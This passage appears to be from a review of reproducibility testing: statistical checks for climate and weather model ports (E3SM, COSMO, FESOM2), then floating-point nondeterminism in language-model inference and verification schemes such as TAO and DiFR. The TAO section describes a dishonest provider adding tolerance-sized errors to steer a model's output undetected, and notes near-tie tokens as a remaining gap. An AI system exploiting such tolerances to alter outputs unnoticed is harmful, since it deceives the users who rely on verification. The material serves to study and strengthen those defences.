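The test flags a 1% change no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. The correction reduces false alarms and also improves the test's power to detect most of the larger changes, although a test usually gains one at the expense of the other.

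The chance of detecting a change of a given percentage depends heavily on the parameter. A 10% change is almost certain to fail the tests if made to the cloud scheme parameter, but almost certain to pass if made to the mountain drag parameter. For a third parameter, which controls how efficiently storm clouds over the ocean turn water into rain, the tests detected a 0.5% change in 6 to 7% of draws.

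Kelleher and Mahajan advise developers to judge new code against these results. If the code passes, its effect is probably smaller than that of a 5% change to the cloud parameter, since the corrected test would have detected that change more than nine times out of ten. This comparison is more useful than a pass alone, but it applies only to effects similar to those they tested. A mistake may affect the model differently, for instance by warming one region and cooling another so that the global average stays the same. A pass therefore limits the size of only the kinds of change that have been tested, and does not show that nothing changed.

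One referee objected that a model could pass with serious regional errors, because MVK, like CESM's one-year test, uses only global annual averages. Kelleher and Mahajan reply that regional averages contain more random variation, making systematic differences harder to see, and that testing extremes takes far more runs. In earlier work with about 60 runs, extremes of temperature and rainfall often looked the same even when the averages differed. These are good reasons for starting with global averages, but they do not make regional errors less likely.

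Small changes can also add up. Ten changes of 1% to the cloud parameter would each probably pass if tested separately, but together they would almost certainly fail. E3SM's procedure gives some protection because the reference ensemble stays the same until the developers approve a new climate. Each night's runs therefore include all the small changes made since that ensemble was created. But when the total causes a failure, the developers may blame the latest change alone, and each new reference ensemble makes the accumulated changes part of the baseline.

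### Compiler settings and finer grids

Kelleher and Mahajan also tried two compiler settings. One switched off most of the usual optimisations, and the other let the compiler handle floating-point arithmetic less strictly throughout the atmosphere model. The corrected test failed in 0.5 to 0.7% of draws for the first setting and 2.3 to 2.9% for the second, depending on which statistical test they used to compare the variables.

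These rates are lower than the false positive rate for an unchanged model, probably because all 1,000 draws for a setting came from the same 240 runs. If the two groups of 120 happened to have similar averages, nearly every draw from them would pass. The result is good evidence that neither setting has a large effect, but it does not mean that the settings are safer than no change.

The trial of less strict arithmetic was also limited, because E3SM already used that setting for several source files and the trial only extended it to the rest. An earlier study applied aggressive optimisation to the whole model with another compiler and did find a different climate.

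No scientist would use the coarse grid for research, so the developers need to know whether test results from it carry over to finer grids. Kelleher and Mahajan made one comparison on a standard grid, with cells about one degree wide. They changed the cloud parameter by 5%, and the model clearly failed the test, with 22 variables still differing after the correction. This is encouraging, but detecting one large change is only weak evidence that the test would detect small ones.

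### When a test detects too much

The test's power increases with the number of runs. Kelleher and Mahajan consider 30 runs a reasonable compromise for a nightly test, since each additional run occupies another node. With more computing time, developers could detect smaller changes, though they may not want the test to be that sensitive.

E3SM's ocean model shows why. In *Ensuring Statistical Reproducibility of Ocean Model Simulations*, Mahajan describes a test that compares two-year runs at each of 7,153 grid points and applies the same correction. He varied a parameter for the effect of ocean eddies from its normal value of 1,800 square metres per second. With 30 runs in each group, the test detected a reduction to 1,799 every time and a reduction to 1,799.5 about 90% of the time. With 60 runs in each group, it nearly always detected the smaller reduction too.

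The ocean model is driven by a repeating year of average weather, as in CESM's ocean test, so it varies little between runs. This is probably why the test is so sensitive. Mahajan writes that the difference between 1,800 and 1,799 "may not be scientifically significant" and that the test may be too strict. He suggests adjusting its false positive rate so that harmless changes pass. That would help for a given number of runs, but with enough more runs the same tiny difference would fail again.

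The underlying problem is that these tests check for any difference, however small, so their results depend on the size of the ensemble as well as the size of the change. Two versions of a model that round differently may well have very slightly different average climates. A test with enough runs will detect that difference, while a test with too few will miss even an important one.

### Putting the burden of proof on sameness

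MVK assumes that the two climates are the same and fails the new code only if the data contradict this. An equivalence test instead assumes that they differ by at least some margin δ, and passes the new code only if the data rule that out. Drug regulators use equivalence tests for generic medicines. The manufacturer has to show that the amount of drug the body absorbs from the generic is within fixed limits of the amount it absorbs from the original, and a study too small to show this counts as a failure.

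For one variable, the program would calculate the difference d between the two ensembles' averages, in standard deviations of the spread between runs. With n runs on each side and roughly normal values, the 90% confidence interval is

d ± 1.645 × √(2/n)

The new code passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. If the true difference is δ or more, the code has at most a 5% chance of passing.

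| Situation | MVK or a similar test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| Few runs, no real change | Usually passes | Fails |
| Few runs, important change | May pass | Fails |
| Many runs, negligible change | May fail | Passes |
| Many runs, important change | Fails | Fails |

A developer is more likely to pass MVK with fewer runs, so one who wants a change to go unnoticed has an incentive to make fewer. An equivalence test would remove that incentive, because fewer runs would make passing less likely. It would also solve Mahajan's problem if oceanographers could say how large a difference matters to them.

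The main drawback is the amount of computing. With 30 runs on each side, the interval extends 0.42 standard deviations either way. If δ were set to Keller and colleagues' limit of 0.2 standard deviations, even two identical models could never pass. A pass would require at least 136 runs on each side. For an unchanged model to pass nine times out of ten, each side would need about 540 runs, which would raise the computing on E3SM's coarse grid from 53 node-hours per night to roughly 950.

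Those figures are for a single variable. If all 120 have to pass, false passes do not become more common, because one variable with a large change is enough to fail the code. But an unchanged model has 120 chances to fail, so the test needs still more runs or a wider margin. Somebody also has to choose a margin for every variable, and the test would still miss changes in any quantity it left out.

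An equivalence test therefore takes too much computing to run every night, but it may be worthwhile for an occasional decision with lasting consequences. E3SM's developers faced such a decision when they wanted to move a set of standard climate experiments from a supercomputer called Edison to its neighbour, Cori. They compared 100 runs from each machine on the coarse grid and 30 on the standard one, and all three of their tests passed. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the project could use Cori "confidently" for the remaining simulations. The tests had found no difference between the machines, but an equivalence test would have required the developers to decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept and then show that the actual difference was smaller.

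## Moving a weather model to graphics processors: COSMO

COSMO is a regional weather and climate model, meaning it simulates one part of the globe, such as Europe. The Swiss weather service (MeteoSwiss) and its German counterpart have used it for forecasts. When COSMO's developers moved it from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs), they tried to make the two versions match bit for bit. Other researchers later compared the versions statistically, so COSMO shows what each kind of check can find in the same program.

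Porting COSMO to GPUs created many places where mistakes could go unnoticed. Fuhrer, Osuna and colleagues describe the work in *Towards a performance portable, architecture agnostic implementation strategy*. They rewrote the dynamical core, which calculates the motion of the air, in C++ and reworked the remaining Fortran code. The physics, which covers processes such as clouds and radiation, stayed in Fortran, with added instructions that tell the compiler what to run on the GPU. The CPU and GPU versions therefore need different compilers, which can produce code that rounds differently.

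### Making both processors return the same bits

*Designing Bit-Reproducible Portable High-Performance Applications* (Arteaga, Fuhrer and Hoefler, 2014) focuses on two sources of difference, elementary functions and reductions, and proposes portable methods for both. *Reproducible climate and weather simulations* (Charpilloz, Arteaga and colleagues, 2017) explains that COSMO contains no reductions and that its threads never work on the same variable at the same time. Its developers therefore needed portable elementary functions but not order-independent sums.

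Charpilloz and colleagues treated the C++ dynamical core and the Fortran physics differently. The C++ standard gives compilers little freedom to rearrange arithmetic, so in the dynamical core they only had to switch off FMA and supply the portable functions. Fortran compilers have much more freedom. In one line of the physics that combined nine terms, the compiler added the first five and the last four separately, then added the two results.

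To prevent this, the team wrote a preprocessor, a program that edits the source code before compilation. It puts parentheses around every operation so that only one order of evaluation is possible. SixTrack's developers had used parentheses for the same purpose. The preprocessor also replaces Fortran's built-in operator for powers, which programmers cannot redefine, with a call to a portable function. The team also chose strict compiler options and, in most setups, turned off all optimisation.

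On a test machine with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, Charpilloz and colleagues got identical bits with some combinations of compiler and processor, but not all. Zeman and Schär (2022), in *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences*, report a slowdown of 37% on the CPU and 13% on the GPU. The dynamical core hardly slowed down. Nearly all of the loss came from the physics, which took almost two and a half times as long on the CPU because the compiler could no longer rearrange it. Some modules that matter in long simulations still gave different results, and so did simulations that were stopped and restarted.

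Restarts were important because the developers wanted to recompute simulation output, bit for bit, instead of storing all of it. Ten simulated years on a grid with 2.2-kilometre spacing produce 44 terabytes of data, too much to keep for every simulation. The developers proposed saving the model's state only occasionally and recomputing the rest when somebody asks for it, perhaps on a different kind of machine. A scientist studying one storm in detail needs the recomputed weather to contain that storm. Statistical consistency is not enough, because a statistically consistent rerun may have a different storm on a different day.

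Wautelet (2016) added the portable functions to Méso-NH, a French weather model, so that its CPU and GPU versions could use the same operators. LoicReynier's tests on several makes of processor used the same functions. In the same discussion, another programmer reports using them to check a GPU port of a weather model and getting matching results on two combinations of hardware and compiler.

### Comparing ensembles point by point

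Zeman and Schär developed their statistical test to find out whether a routine software update had changed COSMO's behaviour. Piz Daint, the Swiss supercomputer that ran the model, had received new compilers and libraries, and afterwards the model's output was no longer bit-for-bit identical.

Their test area covers most of Europe and part of northern Africa, on a coarse grid with points 50 kilometres apart. To create an ensemble, they multiply each starting value of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture by 1 + 10⁻⁴ × R, where R is a random number between −1 and 1. This change is much larger than the 10⁻¹⁴ common in other tests, so it survives rounding to 32 bits, unlike CESM's. After about 300 simulated hours, the ensemble has the same spread as it would with the smaller change.

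Most of the tests described so far average the output over the globe, a year or both. Zeman and Schär instead compare hourly or instantaneous values at each of 10,098 grid points. At each point they usually apply the Mann–Whitney test, which sorts the values from both ensembles into one list and checks whether those from one ensemble tend to rank higher. If nothing has changed, the test still reports a difference at 5% of points on average.

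Deciding what share of points should count as a real difference is hard because neighbouring points have similar weather, so false differences come in clusters, as they do among E3SM's correlated variables. Rain is also difficult to test because many points are dry in every run, so the test may find differences at fewer than 5% of points even when the two models are very different.

Zeman and Schär therefore measure the limit by comparing the old model with itself. The procedure needs three ensembles, two from the old model (the reference and the control) and one from the new model.

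1. Draw random groups of runs, typically 50 out of 100, from each ensemble.
2. Compare a control group with a reference group at every point, and record the share of points that differ. Repeat this for 100 draws.
3. Take the value that 95% of these shares fall below as the limit.
4. Compare groups from the new model with reference groups in the same way. The new model fails if its average share reaches the limit.

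Suppose that, across 100 comparisons, the control groups differ from the reference groups at 2 to 10% of points, and that the share is below 8% in 95 of them. The limit is then 8%, so a new model that differs at 12% of points on average fails, and one that differs at 6% passes. The program repeats this calculation for every variable and output time, so the limit rises as the weather becomes less predictable.

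Zeman and Schär say that the resulting false positive rate is below 5% but hard to calculate. It is lower because an average over 100 draws varies much less than a single draw. When they tested an unchanged model, they found almost no false alarms except with the largest groups, 150 runs out of 200. For that size they suggest rejecting a new model only if it fails in more than a tenth of all combinations of variable and time.

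### The verdicts

| Change to COSMO | Result |
|---|---|
| CPUs instead of GPUs | No difference in any of 16 variables |
| 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic | Differences in almost all variables, some after one time step |
| Very weak extra smoothing (0.5% of full strength) | Differences in all variables, mostly in the first days |
| Extra smoothing at 0.1% of full strength | Fewer differences, but still in many variables |
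| Minimum vertical mixing of heat lowered from 0.35 to 0.30 | Air temperature usually differs for up to 25 days, soil moisture for longer |
| No allowance for mountains too small for the grid | Differences throughout nearly all of the 90 days |
| Software update of Piz Daint | No difference |

The GPU port passed a test sensitive enough to detect both smoothing changes, although even the stronger one is invisible on a map of average temperatures. Any effect of the port on these variables is therefore probably smaller than that of a barely noticeable change to the model. Zeman and Schär call this an impressive achievement, given how much code the developers had to rework. The evidence for the software update is weaker, because that test used only 50 runs per ensemble and groups of 20.

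They also averaged the output over blocks of up to 16 × 16 points before testing it, which made the test less sensitive to the extra smoothing. This supports the explanation for why a model with weakened diffusion passed CESM's one-year test.

Most of the small changes were detectable only early on. The stronger smoothing, for example, stood out in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level for 60 hours before chaos hid it. Zeman and Schär conclude that short simulations are best even for checking climate models. But their ensembles all began on 28 May 2018, and they judged the port on its first 100 hours. They could have missed a mistake in the treatment of snow, which might have had little effect at that time of year, just as CESM's nine-step test missed an Arctic fault because it started in January.

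When the 32-bit version failed the test, several of the variables that differed after one time step were ones the model calculates only for output, such as cloud cover and surface pressure. Zeman and Schär think that rounding in these final calculations caused the differences, and that after a single step there was not yet enough chaos to hide them. MeteoSwiss had already examined the 32-bit version, judged the differences to be very small, and adopted it for its daily forecasts. It had good reason to, because a simulation that needs four nodes in 64-bit arithmetic often fits on two in 32-bit, which in one case reduced the computing by a factor of about 1.4. So the test correctly detected a change that the forecasters were happy to accept. E3SM's ocean test had the same problem with tiny changes to a parameter.

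### What each check misses and costs

An exact check needs only one run of each version and detects any difference in their results, however small. A mistyped constant that affects a handful of grid points would change some bits, but its effect could easily be too small for a statistical test to detect. Developers can also look for the first variable that differs, as SixTrack's developers did. Zeman and Schär warn that their own test may give "a false sense of security", partly because some code runs only in rare conditions. An exact check also misses errors in code that the test run never reaches.

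But an exact check works only on a version of the program built for it. COSMO's reproducible version had extra parentheses, special functions and, in most setups, no compiler optimisation. If its output is identical on both processors, the developers have probably translated the source code correctly. This is weak evidence that the faster version forecasters use is correct, because an optimising compiler might introduce errors into it. Developers can apply the statistical test directly to the fast version. They can also use it to assess changes that are bound to alter the bits, such as 32-bit arithmetic, which would always fail an exact check.

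The Piz Daint update shows how bit-for-bit comparison and the statistical test can work together. The computing centre recreated the old software environment in a container, which packages a program with its libraries. Zeman and Schär confirmed that the container reproduced their earlier results bit for bit, so they knew it was the right reference. They then used the statistical test to compare it with the updated system.

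The statistical test needs little computing time on such a coarse grid. Ten simulated days take about four minutes on one node, so an ensemble of 50 runs takes three to four node-hours, and the runs can all proceed at once. The published data (2021) contain larger ensembles of five-day runs, with 600 from the GPU version and 200 each from the CPU and 32-bit versions. Users can avoid running the control ensemble by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which E3SM also uses. With this correction, the test in Zeman and Schär's trial detected similar differences but gave three to four times as many false alarms. Exact reproducibility takes more programming time than the statistical test, and it slows every run that has to be reproducible by 13 or 37%.

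The statistical standard is usually enough for climate research. *Limits of reproducibility and hydrodynamic noise in atmospheric regional modelling* compares runs of COSMO's climate version on different computers with runs from different starting states. The simulations drifted apart at times that depended on the state of the atmosphere, regardless of whether a different computer or a different starting state caused the initial disturbance.

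### Rules at ECMWF and tests of ICON

Many modelling centres require bit-identical results within one machine but accept a looser standard between machines. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) requires its forecasting model to give bit-identical results when the number of processors or threads changes. This helps catch bugs, because a mistake in how processors exchange data usually causes a mismatch, as one did in GRIMs. ESCAPE, a European project that ECMWF coordinated, extracted important parts of weather models as small programs to test on new processors. *Batch 1* (Mengaldo, 2016) requires these programs to be reproducible on different hardware only "up to a predefined tolerance".

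ICON, the model that replaced COSMO, is also tested in two ways. According to Ludwig (2019), it must give bit-identical results however the developers divide the globe among processors, and they check this by comparing small simulations on one core and on many. For GPUs, they use a statistical tolerance. A tool called probtest runs a small ensemble on CPUs with tiny changes to the starting state, derives a tolerance for each variable from the spread, and checks whether the GPU's results stay within it. Like Zeman and Schär's approach, probtest bases the limit on the model's own variability, but it needs far fewer runs.

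### FESOM2-JAX: exact on one GPU, approximate on several

In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a newer port of the ocean and sea ice model FESOM2. They used Anthropic's Claude models to translate it from Fortran into C and then into Python. The new code runs on anything from a laptop to 256 GPUs.

On a single device, the standard configuration has to reproduce a stored simulation bit for bit, and an automatic test rejects any code change that breaks the match. On several GPUs, results agree only to within rounding, because the order in which the GPUs combine their sums can vary. The team therefore cannot use ECMWF's test. They first run the multi-GPU code on one device, where it has to match the ordinary code exactly, and then allow for rounding differences when they run it on several GPUs.

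Koldunov and colleagues checked the translation by comparing each routine with its C counterpart on the same inputs. Routines that work on each point separately, or only read neighbouring values, had to agree to about one part in 10¹⁵, while those that add up many contributions had to agree to about one part in 10¹². Such tight limits are possible because each routine runs too briefly for chaos to enlarge the differences.

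They then ran the Python and Fortran models for 1958 to 2019. The average sea surface temperatures in the two models typically differed by 0.004 °C, whereas both models differed from observations by 0.61 °C.

The long run was necessary because an earlier version had passed the tests of individual routines but slowly lost fresh water, which showed up only as a drift in salinity over decades. Since each routine was correct on its own, the team concluded that the fault must lie where two routines met, and found it by checking which conserved quantities failed to balance. A bit-for-bit comparison with a stored run of the same faulty code would have passed every time, and a statistical test of the first few days would almost certainly have passed too.

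In the corrected version, average salinity still drifts steadily away from the Fortran result, by 0.00003 over the 62 years on a scale where seawater is about 35. This is far too little to matter to oceanographers. But with only one run of each model, it is hard to tell whether the drift is due to chance or to a much smaller fault of the same kind.

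## Checking neural networks within error bounds: TAO

Neural networks have the same rounding problems as climate models, because most of their computation is adding up products. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large matrices in one layer after another, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call this calculation a forward pass. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. Providers commonly run models in bfloat16, a number format with only 8 binary digits of precision.

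A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, found that the same question often gets different answers.

### How one token changes an answer

They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They used twelve configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The table shows how much the answers of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across these configurations on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering.

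| | bfloat16 | 16-bit half precision | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of answer length (average per problem) | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Problems on which answers diverged | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average position of the first difference | token 46 | token 430 | none |

The nine-point change in accuracy mentioned in the first section comes from these tests. It is a standard deviation, so the extremes are further apart. On A100 GPUs alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems, depending only on the number of GPUs and the batch size. Models that answer without a long chain of thought varied less, with standard deviations of just under two points on the same problems. Even with 32-bit arithmetic, 24% of the reasoning model's answers on a test of hard programming problems diverged, though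 on average only after more than 5,000 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues show a point where two answers diverge. In one configuration, the model gives "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it writes "know". In another, "have" has 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it writes "have". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to scores that differ by 0.125, which is exactly one ulp for bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32. The two words were therefore probably one ulp apart in the first run and tied in the second. Such near-ties are common in reasoning models, and a long answer has thousands of points where one could occur.

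A single forward pass is short and not chaotic. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of different GPUs at every operation in three networks that used 32-bit arithmetic. The average difference was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, with a few spikes, and did not grow from the first layers to the last. Most such differences never affect the text, because the same token still has the highest score. When one does change a token, the model continues from a different text, and the resulting divergence looks like chaos in the weather. *LLM-42* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which two runs nearly always choose the same next token as long as they have produced the same text so far.

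This makes language models easier to check than weather simulations. A checker can feed the provider's own text into the model and see which token the model would have chosen at each position, instead of generating a second answer to compare with the first. Every comparison then starts from identical input, so earlier differences cannot build up. E3SM's perturbation-growth test uses a similar idea when it compares two models within a single time step.

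Training is more like the weather, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* reports 1,000 training runs of a small network on the same GPU with the same data. Only one operation added numbers in a varying order, yet every run ended with a different set of weights. The networks performed about equally well, much as two simulations with different weather can have the same climate.

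### More digits, fixed orders and deterministic chips

The simplest remedy is to run the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic, but according to Yuan and colleagues this doubles memory use and running time. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights of the matrix layers in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. All the arithmetic then has 32-bit precision, but the model takes up 34% less memory than a full 32-bit version. Accuracy on the AIME problems was 43.3% in each of six configurations on A100 GPUs. On a 500-problem test, it was 86.8% with two GPUs and 86.6% with four, a difference of one problem.

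LayerCast usually makes the differences too small to matter, but it does not remove them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven matrix multiplications, and none gave the same bits on all three types of GPU used. When two GPUs disagreed, at least 88% of the numbers in the result differed, though by no more than five millionths of the result's overall scale. LayerCast also saves no time compared with full 32-bit arithmetic, because the GPU must still read a 32-bit copy of every weight, and reading weights takes most of the time when a model generates text.

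Exact replay requires a fixed order of operations, and the GPUs' matrix units remain an obstacle. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that returns 0 on an L40S's matrix units and 0.0020 on an A100's. Cooper and colleagues avoided the matrix units and fixed the order of every sum. All seven multiplications then matched bit for bit across the three GPUs, and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast.

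Another option is a chip that always runs operations in the same order. In 2024 the team that trained the 1,000 networks tried one made by Groq, whose compiler fixes in advance what the chip does in each clock cycle. Running the small network took 0.066 milliseconds on the Groq chip, compared with 2.17 milliseconds on an H100 GPU using ordinary operations and 3.92 using deterministic ones. Some of the researchers worked for a Groq company, and the team tested only one small network, which they ran but did not train on the chip. The chip's results may also differ from a GPU's, so anyone checking them bit for bit would need the same kind of chip.

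### How TAO settles a dispute

TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, checks whether the result of each operation in a neural network lies within an accepted margin of error, so results don't have to match bit for bit. Checkers need access to the model's weights. A check has four steps.

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of its weights and its list of operations, together with the accepted errors. (A hash is a short code computed from data, and practically any change to the data changes the code.)
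2. A provider runs the model for a user, publishes a hash of the input and output, and puts down a deposit.
3. Anyone may rerun the model and challenge the result within a set period. If nobody does, the result stands.
4. After a challenge, the two sides search for the first operation on which they disagree by more than the accepted error. Only this operation goes to judgment, and the provider loses the deposit if its result is outside the limits.

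The search resembles the search for the first wrong digit in SixTrack. The provider divides the list of operations into parts and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output is too far off. The provider then divides that part, and the process repeats. The networks in the trials had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, so halving the list each time took 11 to 13 rounds. Dividing it into twelve or more parts each time took about three rounds.

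At the end, both sides agree on the operation and its inputs and disagree only about its output. If any number in the output lies outside a worst-case bound from the theory of rounding, a mathematical check is enough to rule against the provider. Otherwise, several committee members rerun the operation on their own machines and vote on whether the output is within narrower limits based on measurements. The vote works only if most members are honest. In the prototype, a program on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain keeps the records and deposits, but a trusted organisation could do so instead.

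### The worst-case bound

The bound for a sum of products shows why theory alone is not enough. Suppose a machine computes s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. Each rounding multiplies the exact result of one operation by 1 + δ, where δ is between −u and u. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, and in bfloat16 it is 2⁻⁸.

The machine rounds each product once when it computes it, and again whenever it adds that product, or a subtotal containing it, to something else. There are n − 1 additions, so no product goes through more than n roundings, whatever the order. The computed sum is therefore

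ŝ = Σ aᵢbᵢ(1 + θᵢ)

where each 1 + θᵢ stands for at most n factors of the form 1 + δ multiplied together. As long as nu is less than 1, θᵢ cannot be larger in size than nu/(1 − nu), which gives

|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × Σ|aᵢbᵢ|

Two honest machines may err in opposite directions, so their results can differ by up to twice this amount. The table gives the bound as a fraction of Σ|aᵢbᵢ|, the sum of the products' absolute values.

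| Number of products | 32-bit | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0008% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 0.024% | No bound, because nu = 16 |

With 128 products in bfloat16, the error could be as large as the sum of the products' absolute values. With 4,096 products, a common number in language models, the formula no longer applies. GPUs usually avoid this by multiplying 16-bit numbers but keeping the running total in 32 bits. Even then, rounding the finished total back to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%.

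The 32-bit bound is looser than it looks, because it is a fraction of the products' total size, which can be much larger than their sum. Suppose the 4,096 products all have a size of about 1 and random signs. They mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of around 64, while the bound allows an error of about 1. A real 32-bit calculation would typically be off by less than 0.0001, because its rounding errors mostly cancel too. The bound is more than 10,000 times as large because it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction.

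Yao and colleagues therefore prefer a probabilistic version, which replaces nu with roughly 4u√n. For 4,096 products, this is 16 times tighter. If rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, the bound holds for each number with a probability of at least 99.93%. But one operation can produce millions of numbers, and a provider fails if any of them is outside the bound. Honest providers are safe in practice only because real errors are usually far below it. In the language model Qwen3-8B, most measured differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while most theoretical bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

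TAO computes these bounds separately for each operation. Carrying them through the whole network would make them far too wide to be useful, so the two sides have to narrow the dispute down first.

### Limits from measurements

To find narrower limits, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operation, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs number by number. They recorded the distribution of the differences, including the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum. At each percentile, they took the largest value from any pair of GPUs and any input, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin.

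A provider's errors have to stay within the limit at every percentile, so it cannot hide a change by giving every number the largest error that an honest provider's machine makes only occasionally. As with CESM's reference ensemble, the limits reflect the differences between runs that the owner has chosen to accept. If an honest provider used a new GPU or library version, its results might fall outside them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring new limits whenever such a case turns up.

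In trials with 1,000 inputs, the measured limits never led to a dispute about an honest result. This is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%, and the trials do not show how often honest results from an unfamiliar GPU would be disputed.

Checking adds little to the computation needed to run the model. The settings that TAO requires made Qwen3-8B 0.3% slower, and the challenger's search during a dispute took as much computation as 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes. But TAO runs models in 32-bit arithmetic, and the 0.3% does not include the overhead of switching from 16-bit. For a provider that now uses bfloat16, the more relevant figure is Yuan and colleagues' estimate that 32-bit arithmetic takes twice the memory and time. TAO could in principle use limits measured in bfloat16, but each rounding error there can be 65,536 times as large, so the limits would have to be much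 wider and a cheat could alter results more without being caught.

### What an adversary could still change

Every tolerance leaves some room for deliberate changes. To measure that room, Yao and colleagues acted as a dishonest provider who knows the limits and adds small errors throughout the network to push it towards a chosen wrong answer. They attacked an image classifier (ResNet-152), a text classifier (BERT-large) and Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, and the ranges cover targets that were easier or harder to reach.

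| Limit on each operation | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0% | 15–59% | 6–13% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured limits, tripled or not | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case bound is clearly too loose, and the committee's narrower limits justify the extra effort. The zeros in the last row are less reassuring for language models than they look, because of how the team chose the targets. For Qwen3-8B, the team drew even the easiest targets at random from the top-scoring fifth of the vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens. The published averages imply that a typical target in this group started about 18 points behind the highest-scoring token, making it tens of millions of times less likely.

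The failed attacks still narrowed the gap in scores, by about 0.8 points on average without the safety margin and by about 2 points with limits three times as wide. If an attacker could shift closer rivals as much, 0.8 points would be enough to promote a token with half the favourite's probability, and 2 points would be enough to promote one with about an eighth. "Know" and "have" were only 0.125 points apart. TAO is therefore good at stopping a provider from making the model write something absurd, but the trials do not show that it stops a provider from choosing between two plausible words, which can change the rest of the answer.

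Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a rule for near-ties in advance, such as taking whichever token comes first in alphabetical order. Honest machines would then usually agree on the token, and a dishonest provider would have less choice. However, the rule needs a limit for how close two scores must be to count as a near-tie, and two machines' results may fall on opposite sides of that limit, as they can with Fisher's rounded sums.

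*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for verified AI computations, argues that resolving disputes requires bit-identical results. Two parties can then settle a disagreement by checking whether their results are equal, whereas a tolerance makes agreement only probable. TAO does reach a definite verdict on each disputed operation, but that verdict depends on measured error limits and, in harder cases, on a committee's vote.

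TAO is more reliable against a provider who wants to save money. According to Yao and colleagues, swapping the model for a smaller one or secretly reducing the precision of its weights typically produces errors far outside even the theoretical bounds. If the penalty is high enough, only some results need to be checked. For example, if a dishonest provider has a 5% chance of being caught each time, cheating loses money on average once the penalty is more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating.

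### Checking the text itself: DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks only the text that a provider returns. The method works with bfloat16 and ordinary software, and the provider need not record intermediate results. It also covers random sampling, which most chatbots use instead of greedy decoding.

Many programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers and should pick the same token. The checker feeds the provider's text into a trusted copy of the model and computes for each token

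d = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

When both pick the same token, d is zero. It is small when rounding has reversed a near-tie, and large when the model would hardly have chosen the token. The checker averages d over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines. Reading a finished text is faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

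More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. But a provider who uses lower-precision arithmetic often matches more than 95% of tokens too, so a short text may contain little evidence of the change. Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers to separate honest batches of tokens from altered ones and evaluated the classifiers at a false positive rate of 1%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, honest runs came from A100 and H200 GPUs, used alone or in groups of four.

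| Change by the provider | Tokens needed for near-perfect detection |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | 100 to 300 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 300 to 1,000 |
| Stored intermediate results reduced to 8 bits | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Sampling temperature (degree of randomness) raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | Not detected with 10,000 |

When the checker used the same GPUs and software as the provider, the method also needed only a few thousand tokens to detect the small change in temperature. Differences between honest machines thus make small changes harder to detect, as they did when CESM's developers added compilers to their ensemble.

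Here too, somebody has to decide which machines count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues originally included a second software package, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B its results differed from the reference about as much as those computed with 8-bit intermediate results. They left it out of the main analysis because including it would have meant accepting the 8-bit computation too. They say users must ultimately decide whether such a difference is harmless.

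Some mismatches come from differences in the input rather than the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. At least two differed from the reference partly because they used an older template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 38% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs, and the differences disappeared once they held the date constant. Anyone comparing two results has to check that the inputs match character for character before attributing a difference to the hardware.

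DiFR is harder to cheat than a simpler check that measures only the average likelihood of the provider's tokens. A provider with a degraded model can pass the simpler check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. This doesn't work when the provider and checker share a seed, because the checker then knows which token should come next. A user can also request greedy answers and check them without a seed, but a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and use the proper model only for them.

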